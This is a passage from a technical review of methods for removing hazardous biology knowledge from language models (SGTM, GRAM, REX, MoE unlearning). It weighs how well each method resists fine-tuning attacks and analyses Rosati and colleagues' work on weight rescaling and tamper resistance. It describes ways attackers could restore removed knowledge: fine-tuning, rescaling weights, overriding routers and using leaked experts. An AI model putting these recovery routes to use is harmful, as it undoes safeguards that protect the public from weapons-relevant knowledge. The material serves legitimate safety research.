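The number of tokens a filtered model needs to catch up depends heavily on the test. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on medicine after about 0.1 million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than the weak-filter model needed here. This is probably partly because they measured loss on PubMed papers, while their models had trained on web pages. A little fine-tuning could lower a filtered model's loss by teaching it the style of PubMed papers, which the unfiltered model hadn't learned either. In the Wikipedia test here, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of article, so a filtered model couldn't gain the same advantage by learning the style.

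A model may also relearn biology slowly because of general damage, and SGTM had left the model slightly worse at general knowledge than filtering had. To check this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had slightly worse general knowledge than the SGTM model. The SGTM model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's for only about the first 100 steps.

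So general damage probably explains part of why SGTM seemed to match strict filtering, but the model still did about as well as one that had never trained on the biology articles. SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, and then the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take the faster early drop to mean that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially.

### How much biology there was to delete

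An appendix to the paper reports that the SGTM model already had an 85% compute penalty on biology before the researchers deleted anything, which makes the result harder to interpret as a test of deletion. The penalty means that an ordinary model would have reached the same biology loss with 15% of its training. The labelled biology text could train only 1.7% of the SGTM model's weights, and the model learned it poorly. Much of the biology missing after deletion had therefore never been learned well, so this version of SGTM is more like filtering the training data than it first appears.

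The researchers also tried a looser version, with 256 biology neurons per layer and fewer restrictions on the other weights.

| Version | Biology penalty before deletion | Biology penalty after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM as tested on relearning | 85% | 99% |
| Looser SGTM | 30% | 88% |

The looser version is a better example of a model that learns biology and then loses it. It also removes less than the weak filter, which reached 95%. The relearning results all come from the stricter version, so they don't show how long the deletion would last in a model that had learned biology properly. The looser version lets biology text change more of the weights that remain, so its deletion would probably be less durable.

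Shilov and colleagues also measured only loss, because their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP. They checked whether a few extreme tokens caused the higher biology loss, and found that it had risen across a wide range of tokens. But loss still reflects vocabulary and style as well as factual knowledge.

The researchers targeted everything Wikipedia classifies as biology. A developer worried about weapons would want to remove only a small part of that subject, which is harder to separate from the rest. Hazardous text would also make up far less than 3.7% of the training data, so the biology weights would have less to learn from. The method worked about equally well when the researchers removed military topics instead, so it doesn't depend on something specific to biology. They expect it to be vulnerable, as data filtering is, when someone puts the missing information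 in the prompt.

### Whether the deleted units can come back

SGTM sets the incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias of each reserved feed-forward neuron to zero. As with the neurons Pochinkov and Schoots pruned, ordinary training therefore can't reactivate them.

The same holds for the attention heads. A head takes a weighted average of vectors from other tokens and passes the result on. With attention weights $a_s$, its output is

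$$W_O\,o,\qquad o=\sum_s a_s W_V x_s ,$$

and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_O}=g\,o^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_V}=\sum_s a_s\,(W_O^{\top}g)\,x_s^{\top}.$$

If $W_V$ and $W_O$ are both zero, then $o=0$ and $W_O^{\top}g=0$, so neither matrix changes. The matrices that determine $a_s$ get no gradient either, because the head's output is zero whichever tokens it attends to. A leftover bias inside the head could make some of these gradients nonzero, but the paper's list of parameters doesn't include one.

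The recovery after 350 steps must therefore have happened in the remaining 98% of the model. Shilov and colleagues didn't test what happens if an attacker first replaces the zeros with random numbers. Doing so probably wouldn't speed up recovery much, since random numbers contain no biology knowledge.

### GRAM: a larger version with several removable parts

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a successor called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The work comes from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and it is the closest thing to a larger replication of SGTM. Each feed-forward layer gets several small extra modules, one for each sensitive topic:

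$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

The switch $m_i$ is 1 when module $i$ is on and 0 when it is off. Training on a virology paper turns on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. After training, the developer can delete any combination of modules, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible models.

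Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the tested model. Their first test used a small model and children's stories on different topics. The table shows the ratios for the topics they removed, before and after brief fine-tuning on those topics.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
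|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering, while unlearning was almost completely reversed. The filtered models start as high as 0.78 because children's stories are similar to one another.

In the same experiment, removal was more durable when stories on a removable topic never trained the shared weights. The ratio after fine-tuning was 0.78 in that case. It was 0.97 when the stories always trained those weights, so removal gave almost no lasting protection. But training the shared weights also made the model better at the topic while its module was still in place, with a ratio of 1.04 rather than 0.88. The strict and looser versions of SGTM show the same tradeoff between learning a topic well and removing it durably.

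The researchers then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Virology made up only 0.25% of the data, a more realistic share than in the Wikipedia experiment. The shared weights learned from half of the batches on these topics. Fine-tuning brought the removed topics back about as far as it did in the filtered models, and it undid most of MaxEnt's effect.

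This fine-tuning used only about 0.5 million tokens per topic, less than a hundredth of the biology text that the SGTM model needed for full recovery. The result shows that GRAM resists a small attack as well as filtering does, but not how much training would restore the removed knowledge.

The small size of the attack also makes the results on scale harder to interpret. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they fell further behind ordinary models on the removed topics and recovered less after fine-tuning. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, bypassing the protection therefore became relatively harder and more expensive. However, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 0.5 million tokens, even though larger models had more training data. By the paper's figures, this was equivalent to about a fifth of the virology text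 used to train the smallest ordinary model, but only about 0.2% of the virology text used for the largest. Roland and colleagues say they expected recovery to shrink for this reason. In their blog post, they add that larger models are still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the topics meant to be removed.

The evidence for GRAM is stronger when labels are missing. When the researchers hid half the labels from a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on removed topics before any fine-tuning was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Absorption therefore seems to work on real scientific text as well as on Spanish stories. The hidden labels were again random, and the team lists labelling errors that depend on the content as an open question.

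When the labels were complete, a simpler method matched GRAM on removal and resistance to fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, then added each topic back through a small LoRA add-on that they could delete later. This worked less well when they combined several add-ons. A developer who has good labels and only wants to publish a model without virology can publish the filtered model, without using SGTM or GRAM. Those methods are more useful if the labels are poor, or if the developer also wants to keep a version with the virology for approved users.

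Neither method has a track record in a finished product. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Both methods also have to be in place from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added new parts to an already pretrained model to hold the hazardous knowledge, then applied SGTM's masking rule. With those parts deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP. The rule keeps new biology text from changing the original weights, but it doesn't remove the biology knowledge already in them.

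## Moving biology knowledge into removable experts: REX

That 68.4% comes from a stripped-down version of REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026. REX tries to do to a finished model what SGTM does during pretraining, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one. It requires a mixture-of-experts design, which many recent open-weight models have.

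### How a router chooses experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the neurons in each feed-forward part. A mixture-of-experts model splits that part into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the main example in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, has 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for any one token. Each of its 40 layers has 256 experts, a router that picks eight of them for each token, and a shared expert that processes every token.

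The router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by this matrix to get a score for each expert, $r(x)=W_r x$, and keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores. The output of these experts is

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathrm{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The weights $g_i(x)$ add up to 1 and are larger for experts with higher scores.

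A developer can cleanly delete an expert along with its row in the router. If training had put all the hazardous biology in a few experts, removal would be easy. But the experts a router picks most often for virology may be ones it picks often for everything, and attention and the shared expert also contain knowledge.

### Unlearning inside experts that stay

An earlier approach leaves all the experts in the model and tries to unlearn inside the right one. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary unlearning often damages mixture-of-experts models more than others. During unlearning, the routers gradually redirected hazardous text from the experts that had handled it to others that held less knowledge of the topic. The forget loss fell, but unlearning bypassed the experts that held the knowledge and damaged experts that had little of it. This happened even with frozen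 routers, because a router's choice depends on vectors from earlier layers, which were still changing.

SEUF therefore picks the single expert with the highest average weight on the forget set. It trains only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the parameters, and adds a loss that keeps the router choosing that expert. When Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU to all of Qwen1.5-MoE, the WMDP score fell from 41.9% to 26.1%, but MMLU fell from 59.8% to 35.6%. With SEUF, WMDP fell to 25.4% and MMLU only to 53.5%.

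Changing one expert is unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about the topic. In each layer of another model, 6 to 9 of the 64 experts handled most of the hazardous text, and SEUF leaves all but one of them unchanged. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that the knowledge in the other experts survives and that someone with the weights could get at it by overriding the router. The edited expert probably lowers the score by disrupting what the rest of the network does with hazardous text, much as RMU's noise does. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a SEUF model with optimised prompts and recovered nothing, but a prompt attack doesn't test how the model would respond to fine-tuning.

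Routing also makes it hard to protect general knowledge. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point out that a token can change only the experts that process it. In gradient difference, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, the gradient for expert $j$ is

$$-\,p_j^{f}\,\bar g_j^{f}+\lambda\,p_j^{r}\,\bar g_j^{r},$$

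where $p_j^f$ and $p_j^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert, $\bar g_j^f$ and $\bar g_j^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the retain set. Suppose an expert processes 20% of the forget tokens and 1% of the retain tokens. With $\lambda=1$, the forget gradient then counts twenty times as much as the retain gradient, so unlearning can wreck whatever else the expert does. Raising $\lambda$ protects every expert, including those that were already safe.

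### How REX moves the knowledge

REX adds new experts, moves as much of the hazardous knowledge into them as it can, and then deletes them. The researchers used the biology papers that accompany WMDP as hazardous text and educational web pages as general text.

They first count how often the router picks each expert for the two kinds of text and take the difference:

$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{hazardous}}-f_i^{\text{general}} .$$

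Suppose the router picks one expert for 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of general ones, and another for 15% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones. The second is the better candidate for copying because the difference is larger, even though the router picks the first more often on hazardous text. In each layer, the researchers copy the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows, which takes Qwen3.5 from 256 experts per layer to 264. They also scale down the eight originals, by half in this case. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous text, but setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.

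The model then trains on both kinds of text under a masking rule taken from SGTM. Hazardous text can change only the copies and the routers, while general text can change only the original experts and the routers. All other weights stay fixed. The copies are switched off whenever the model processes general text, so the original experts learn to work without them. Since hazardous text never trains the original experts, the researchers expect the hazardous knowledge stored in them to fade.

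The paper's table of settings lists a learning rate of zero for the copies in the Qwen3.5 biology run, so this stage did not change them. The hazardous text trained only the routers. In the paper's main example, then, moving the knowledge meant copying experts, redirecting hazardous text to the copies and leaving the originals to forget.

Two additional losses do the redirecting. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the copies. The first loss penalises the model if this share is too low on hazardous text or too high on general text:

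$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_h\max(0,\;0.75-\bar z) & \text{on hazardous text},\\ \lambda_s\max(0,\;\bar z-0.02) & \text{on general text}.\end{cases}$$

This isn't enough by itself, because a copy can still make it into the top eight on general text with a very small weight. The second loss therefore compares $h_{\max}$, the highest score of any copy, with $s_K$, the eighth-highest score among the original experts:

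$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\big).$$

With a margin $\delta$ of 0.1, an $s_K$ of 2.00 and an $h_{\max}$ of 2.05, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero when the copy's score falls to 1.90.

In the three models tested, this raised the copies' share of the routing weight on biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. The original experts therefore still received 24–35% of the weight on hazardous text.

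Finally, the researchers delete the copies and run a light RMU pass on the experts in three early layers to suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge.

### Deletion did less than the RMU pass

The table shows WMDP-Bio scores, in per cent, at each stage and for the original model after the same RMU pass alone. Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 are other open mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Original | Copies deleted | Copies deleted, then RMU | RMU pass only |
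|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 48.5 |

Qwen3.5 lost 50.8 points, 20.3 from moving and deleting experts and 30.5 from the RMU pass. In Gemma 4, deletion accounts for less than a fifth of the loss.

The paper's abstract gives a more impressive figure. Deleting the copies lowers Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changes its MMLU score by less than 3. The WMDP-Bio comparison was made after the RMU pass, when the model scores 80.8% with the copies put back and 32.4% without them. The researchers conclude that the hazardous knowledge is stored in the copies. However, deleting the copies before the RMU pass lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. The RMU pass took place without the copies, so it can't have added knowledge to them.

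More likely, most of the 48.4 points come from the copies letting hazardous text bypass RMU. RMU trained the remaining experts in a few early layers to scramble hazardous text. With the copies in place, the routers send most of that text to them, so it largely avoids the scrambling. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why putting the copies back restores far more than deleting them removed.

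The copies contain something specific to biology. Deleting them from Intern-S2 lowered its WMDP-Bio score to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts, in five trials, left it at about 79%.

Xie and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason why so much knowledge remained. REX relies on general text to make the original experts forget, but an expert changes only when the router sends it some of that text. The original experts that specialise most in hazardous biology probably receive the least general text, and so change least. Attention and the shared experts stay fixed during this stage, so any biology knowledge they contain remains.

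The additional steps improved only modestly on SGTM's masking rule. In Intern-S2, the score after deletion was 68.4% with the masking rule alone and 64.3% with the full method. The full method scored 70.2% without the routing losses and 65.9% without the rule that switches off the copies on general text. Each score comes from one training run, and the number of questions alone gives it a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

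General knowledge also fell more than the figure in the abstract suggests. The original Qwen3.5 scored 82.4% on MMLU, and REX reduced this to 77.2%. Most of the drop came from ten biology and health subjects, where the average fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. The average for the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. RMU, run as a separate baseline with its own settings, left MMLU at 82.4%. The researchers argue that RMU only suppresses answers to hazardous questions, while REX also removes the surrounding knowledge. They may be right, but a model that scores 20 points lower on ordinary biology and medicine is much less useful to a medical student.

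### Two hundred and fifty million tokens of post-training

The researchers then fine-tuned each model in the same way on 250 million tokens of general instruction data. They compared REX with nine unlearning methods, leaving out any that had badly damaged the model. In Qwen3.5, fine-tuning raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 44.1% to 78.3% for the RMU model and from 32.4% to 42.8% for the REX model. The RMU model regained about 87% of the accuracy it had lost, and the REX model regained about 20%. REX also ended with the lowest biology score on the other two models.

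REX's final score is also close to what a model could get by always picking the longest option, so it may reflect very little biology knowledge.

But the researchers fine-tuned the RMU model as it was, whereas with REX they restored the deleted copies, fine-tuned the complete model, and deleted the copies again before testing. According to the paper, the routers keep sending text related to hazardous biology to the copies during fine-tuning. What the model learns from that text goes mainly into the copies and is deleted with them, while general improvements stay. The copies may also help preserve the effects of the RMU pass, because if hazardous text mostly bypasses the scrambled experts, fine-tuning is less likely to repair them.

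This is a reasonable procedure for a developer. Companies usually remove knowledge from a base model and then train it to follow instructions, and REX lets them do this without restoring most of what they removed. The paper argues that researchers should compare removal methods on the model a developer delivers, and by that standard REX did much better than the others.

Unlike the developer, someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the copies and can't put them back, so anything they teach the model is stored in weights that stay in it. The paper opens by saying that a released model should remain safe when others fine-tune it, but its main result covers only the developer's own post-training.

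### Fine-tuning the model without the copies

One test in the paper's ablations is closer to what happens after release. The researchers fine-tuned the model directly on the same 250 million tokens after the copies had been deleted and the RMU pass was done. They treat this run as a control to show how much a developer gains by putting the copies back. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores before and after fine-tuning, with the share of lost accuracy regained in brackets.

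| Model | REX, copies put back for training | REX, trained without the copies | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4 → 42.8 (20%) | 32.4 → 63.0 (60%) | 44.1 → 78.3 (87%) |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6 → 55.0 (47%) | 29.6 → 64.6 (65%) | 37.4 → 82.0 (97%) |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6 → 41.3 (17%) | 33.6 → 55.7 (49%) | 29.2 → 60.8 (64%) |

Without the copies, REX regained half to two-thirds of its lost accuracy. The fine-tuning data can't explain much of this recovery, because the researchers had removed its life-science parts. Repair of the models' general abilities can't explain much of it either, because in Qwen3.5, MMLU rose by only 2.2 points while WMDP-Bio rose by 30.6. Most of the regained knowledge must therefore have been in the weights already.

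That is a poor result on what should be the easiest test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed a similar test in which the fine-tuning text was Wikipedia.

Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU pass in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 but left the effect of the deletion in place. Qwen3.5 ended at 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% it had scored after deletion and before the RMU pass, and Intern-S2 ended at 64.6%, compared with 64.3%. Gemma 4 ended at 55.7%, well below the 70.2% it had scored after deletion, so some of the RMU pass's effect evidently survived fine-tuning in that model.

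Deletion therefore still helped. Even when the researchers trained REX without the copies, it ended with a lower score than every usable unlearning method on all three models. The cleanest comparison uses the same RMU pass with and without the earlier steps. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 63.0% with those steps and 78.8% without them, and the gap was also about 16 points in the other two models.

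It is unclear whether that 16-point gap would survive a more serious attempt at recovery. We would expect a real deletion to leave a stable gap when the fine-tuning data contain no biology, but this doesn't show how fast the model would relearn the missing knowledge from biology papers. The paper reports no fine-tuning on biology text, no test on held-out facts, and no control model that had never learned the biology.

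The researchers also ran the direct test on the base model, before it had learned to follow instructions. They don't report any further fine-tuning of the finished public model, which went through post-training with the copies in place. I would guess that it would show a similar recovery, because it still depends on the RMU pass for much of its low score.

### A second model from the same laboratory

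Shanghai AI Laboratory has since used REX on another of its models, Safin-1, which also has 35 billion parameters. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a system in which the developer keeps finding weaknesses in a model and retraining it to fix them. Each round of retraining could bring removed knowledge back, so the removal has to last. This time, a single set of 16 copied experts per layer covered both biology and cybersecurity.

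The biology results were very similar to those for Qwen3.5. REX lowered Safin-1's WMDP-Bio score from 82.6% to 36.2%. After 250 million tokens of post-training, the score was 40.8% when the researchers put the copies back for training and 64.0% when they didn't, which means the model regained about 10% and 60% of the lost points, respectively. RMU alone lowered the score only to 56.9%, and post-training returned it to 81.7%.

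The team then gave the model safety training, again with the copies in place, and deleted them afterwards. The resulting model scored 43.7% on WMDP-Bio. The removal therefore lasted through two consecutive stages of the developer's own training, although the score rose slightly at each. The same laboratory ran both studies, and neither tested whether training on biology text would bring the knowledge back.

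*Safin-1.5* recommends training the complete model for every update because fine-tuning the pruned model brings back so much of the removed knowledge. A developer who follows this advice has to store the deleted experts, and keep them secret, for as long as it updates the model. Putting them back into the Qwen3.5 base model raised its WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training, so a leak could undo the removal more completely than fine-tuning did.

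## Whether removing information guarantees slow recovery

Work on filtering, SGTM and REX rests on the hope that once biology knowledge is gone from the weights, an attacker will need a lot of fine-tuning to restore it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues prove that removal doesn't guarantee this, because a model can contain zero information about a task and still learn it in a single step. They also retested the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that the models' apparent resistance was an artefact.

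The proof holds up, but the retest supports a much weaker conclusion than the one they draw from it.

### What such a guarantee would look like

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a correct answer $Y$ and some output $Z$ of the model, it is

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is what remains once someone has seen $Z$. If $Y$ is equally likely to be yes or no, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An output that always reveals the answer has 1 bit of information about it, one that is right 90% of the time has about 0.53, and one that is unrelated to the answer has none.

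A guarantee would set a minimum recovery time based on the amount of information measured in the model. Recovery time is the number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring the loss down to a chosen threshold. A developer who measured zero bits of biology information could then promise, for example, that recovery would take at least 5,000 steps. The promise would have to hold for every model with that amount of information and every attack in a stated class, so one counterexample would refute it.

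For filtering, Rosati and colleagues use the information that the final weights contain about the excluded documents, which is zero if those documents had no influence on training. For unlearning and pruning, they use the information that one of the model's internal outputs contains about the right answers.

### One function, two speeds

A toy model with two weights multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. We want an input of 1 to give an output of 2, so the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$, and its gradients are $(ab-2)\,b$ for $a$ and $(ab-2)\,a$ for $b$. Here are two copies of the model after one training step of size 0.01.

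| Copy | $a$ | $b$ | Output before | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Lopsided | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 |

Before training, both copies give the same output for every input, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. But the lopsided copy reaches the target in one step, while the balanced one needs about 130 steps to get to 1.99. In the lopsided copy, the large $a$ gives $b$ a large gradient and then multiplies the change in $b$. To a first approximation, the output moves in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the balanced copy and about 100 for the lopsided one.

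Mutual information doesn't capture this difference, because the two copies produce identical outputs. Any guarantee based on it must therefore hold for the copy that recovers fastest. If an attacker can easily convert a slow copy into a fast one, the recovery speed of the version the developer released doesn't matter much.

In the toy model, the lopsided copy trains faster only if both copies use the same step size. With a step size of 0.41, the balanced copy goes from 1 to 1.99 in one step, while the lopsided copy overshoots to about 42. An attacker who tunes the step size for each copy would find them equally easy to train. Tuning helps less in large networks, where one step size has to suit billions of weights, but if the retest compares models at a single step size, the result may still mostly reflect which model that step size happened to suit.

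The optimiser matters too. On its first step, Adam, which is common in language-model training, moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of gradient size. With steps of 0.01, it would take the balanced copy to 1.02 and the lopsided one to 1.10, so the lopsided copy would change about five times as much, rather than fifty.

Rosati and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in BERT-Tiny. They rescaled some weights of one scrubbed model without changing its outputs, and its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25, less than the never-trained control's average of 75. They tried three learning rates and reported the best for each copy. Both copies did best at the highest rate, so an even higher one might have helped the slower copy catch up.

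### Setting the last weight to zero

The paper's main counterexample closely resembles pruning. Suppose the lower part of a network computes a feature $X$, which is $+1$ when the right answer is yes and $-1$ when it is no. The last layer has one weight, $a$, and outputs $Z=aX$. The trained model has $a=1$, so its output is always right.

A developer now prunes the model by setting $a$ to zero. The output is 0 for every question, so $I(Y;Z)=0$ exactly. This is a stricter condition than a low test score or a failed probe, because no method that uses only the output can do better than guessing.

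Then an attacker fine-tunes the model on a question with its answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(aX-Y)^2$. Since $Y=X$ and $X^2=1$, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2,\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da}=a-1 .$$

At $a=0$ the gradient is $-1$, so one step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and restores the model completely. With a step size of 0.1, the loss would fall below 0.01 in 19 steps.

The same thing happens in a full-sized final layer with output $W\phi(x)+b$. The derivative of the output with respect to $W$ depends on the features $\phi(x)$ but not on $W$. Setting $W$ to zero therefore removes all information about the answer from the output, but leaves the layer exactly as responsive to training as before. This is the earlier case of a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero but whose incoming weights are intact.

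Pruning both weights instead of one can prevent recovery. If the output is $abX$, a model with $a=0$ and $b=1$ recovers in one step, while a model with $a=0$ and $b=0$ never recovers under ordinary training. Both models output zero, so their outputs contain zero information, and the measure that was supposed to predict recovery time is the same for both.

Rosati and colleagues also tried this on a real language model, Pythia-160M. They trained a small set of extra layers on top of the frozen model to sort news articles into four topics, then set one of those layers to zero so that its output was the same for every article. When they retrained only the zeroed layer, the median run passed 70% accuracy after a single update. When they made the signal entering that layer 50 times weaker, the median rose to 306 updates, and with a slightly weaker signal still, no run passed 70% within 500 updates.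 All these models started with zero information. A proportionately higher learning rate would have cancelled the slowdown exactly, so the weak signal wasn't a real obstacle to recovery either.

In this experiment, the layer beneath the zeroed one had already been trained on the news topics, so the experiment is a fair model of pruning only the last step in the network's processing of biology, but a poor model of removing the biology throughout the network.

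### What zero information does guarantee

Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure is harder to satisfy because it applies to all the weights, not just one output. Setting the last layer to zero would fail their test if a deeper feature still encoded a fact such as the founding year of the World Health Organization.

The counterexample can still satisfy a condition on all the weights, but only because its task is so easy. Rosati and colleagues point out that perfect filtering could also produce the one-weight model. If $X$ is the model's input, $a$ reaches 1 in one step even if the weights have never had any contact with the excluded data. The input already contains the answer, so the model only has to learn to repeat it.

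An arbitrary date is different, because training cannot put it into the model if the weights and the fine-tuning data together reveal nothing about it. A basic rule of information theory is that processing cannot create information about something unrelated to its inputs. Zero information in the weights therefore guarantees that an attacker has to supply the missing facts, but not that the model will be slow to learn them once the attacker does.

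Hazardous biology probably includes both kinds of knowledge. The result of a particular experiment may be close to arbitrary, whereas a general principle may follow from ordinary biology that the developer wanted to keep. I expect the one-step example resembles the second kind more than the first.

### When the model saw the data

Conversely, a model can keep all the information but learn slowly. Rosati and colleagues show this by changing only the order of the training data.

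Their model has one weight, $\theta$, which is also its prediction. The weight starts at zero, and the model trains on one harmful example, whose label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and on many safe examples with the label 0. Suppose each training step moves the weight halfway to the current label. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. If ten safe examples follow it, they halve the weight ten times, to about $\pm0.0005$.

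The sign of the weight still reveals the label in both models, so each contains the full 1 bit. The table shows how many smaller steps each model would need to reduce the loss on the harmful example to 0.01, if each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance.

| Training | Information in the weight | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful example last | 1 bit | 12 |
| Ten safe examples after it | 1 bit | 19 |
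| Harmful example left out | 0 bits | 19 |

The second model has all the information and the third has none, yet they recover equally slowly. A relearning test with a never-trained control would count the second model as erased, even though anyone could read the answer from the sign of the weight. This example depends on perfect precision, since rounding the weight to two decimal places would remove the information. It also shows that comparing a model with a never-trained control, the best standard available for these tests, measures how easily training recovers the knowledge, not whether any remains.

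In two experiments with Pythia-160M, the researchers varied when training on a target task took place within a longer run, while keeping the amount of that training fixed. Recovery tended to be faster when the target task came later. For sorting news articles, the effect was sharp only when the task came near the end. The effect was weaker for generating text. The researchers didn't measure how much information the weights contained, so these experiments support the claim that order affects recovery speed but not the claim that information stayed constant.

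### The retest of *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models stayed behind the unfiltered one through 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology papers. Rosati and colleagues later rescaled the public versions of the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one without changing either model's outputs. One rescaling made the filtered model learn faster, and the other made the unfiltered model learn more slowly.

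They fine-tuned for one pass on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and kept the other 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, each with the training questions in a different order. The last column is the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
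| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The released models were about 10 points apart on the training questions after all 293 updates. Speeding up the filtered model removed the gap. Slowing down the unfiltered model reversed the ranking, so the model that had trained on the biology documents appeared more resistant than the one that hadn't.

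The held-out questions are the better measure, because a model can score well on training questions by memorising them. On the held-out questions, speeding up the filtered model reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6. That is six questions out of 100, so the remaining gap could be due to chance or to knowledge that the filtered model lacks.

From these results, Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for how the weights are written. Their runs don't establish this, mainly because they compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one as released. By their own argument, the comparison should use the fastest version of each model that an attacker can reach. If the same treatment also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap could reappear.

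The slowed-down model is even less informative. It shows that a developer could make a model look resistant without removing anything, but an attacker has no reason to slow a model down. The slowed-down model also may not have been learning slowly. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model at 52.8% on the full benchmark before any fine-tuning. If it started near that on these 100 questions, it ended about 10 points lower, which would suggest that the fine-tuning damaged it.

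All the runs also used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, the setting where the toy model gives a misleading comparison. An earlier result in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati and colleagues, suggests how much the learning rate can matter. The same filtered model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio in 126 steps at one learning rate, but reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at a lower rate.

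Finally, 293 updates on short quiz questions is a very different attack from 10,000 steps on scientific papers. A model can gain a lot on a quiz by learning how to take it, and the retest doesn't show whether the filtered model would have caught up in the longer attack. The retest also doesn't affect evidence unrelated to recovery speed, such as the filtered models' near-chance scores when they couldn't see the answer options.

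The retest does show that a gap in recovery speed in one set-up doesn't prove that one model has less knowledge than the other. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget", which is closer to what they found. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

### Recovery costs in matched models

Other studies give a better idea of whether filtering slows an attacker. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that recovered each model fastest, which avoids one weakness of the retest. In their largest models, DETER kept its twentyfold advantage over filtering after this tuning, so an unsuitable learning rate can't easily explain it. But they didn't test whether rewriting the weights would speed up either model's recovery.

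In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with viral proteins filtered out, along with a matched unfiltered model at each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until each predicted viral sequences as well as its unfiltered counterpart.

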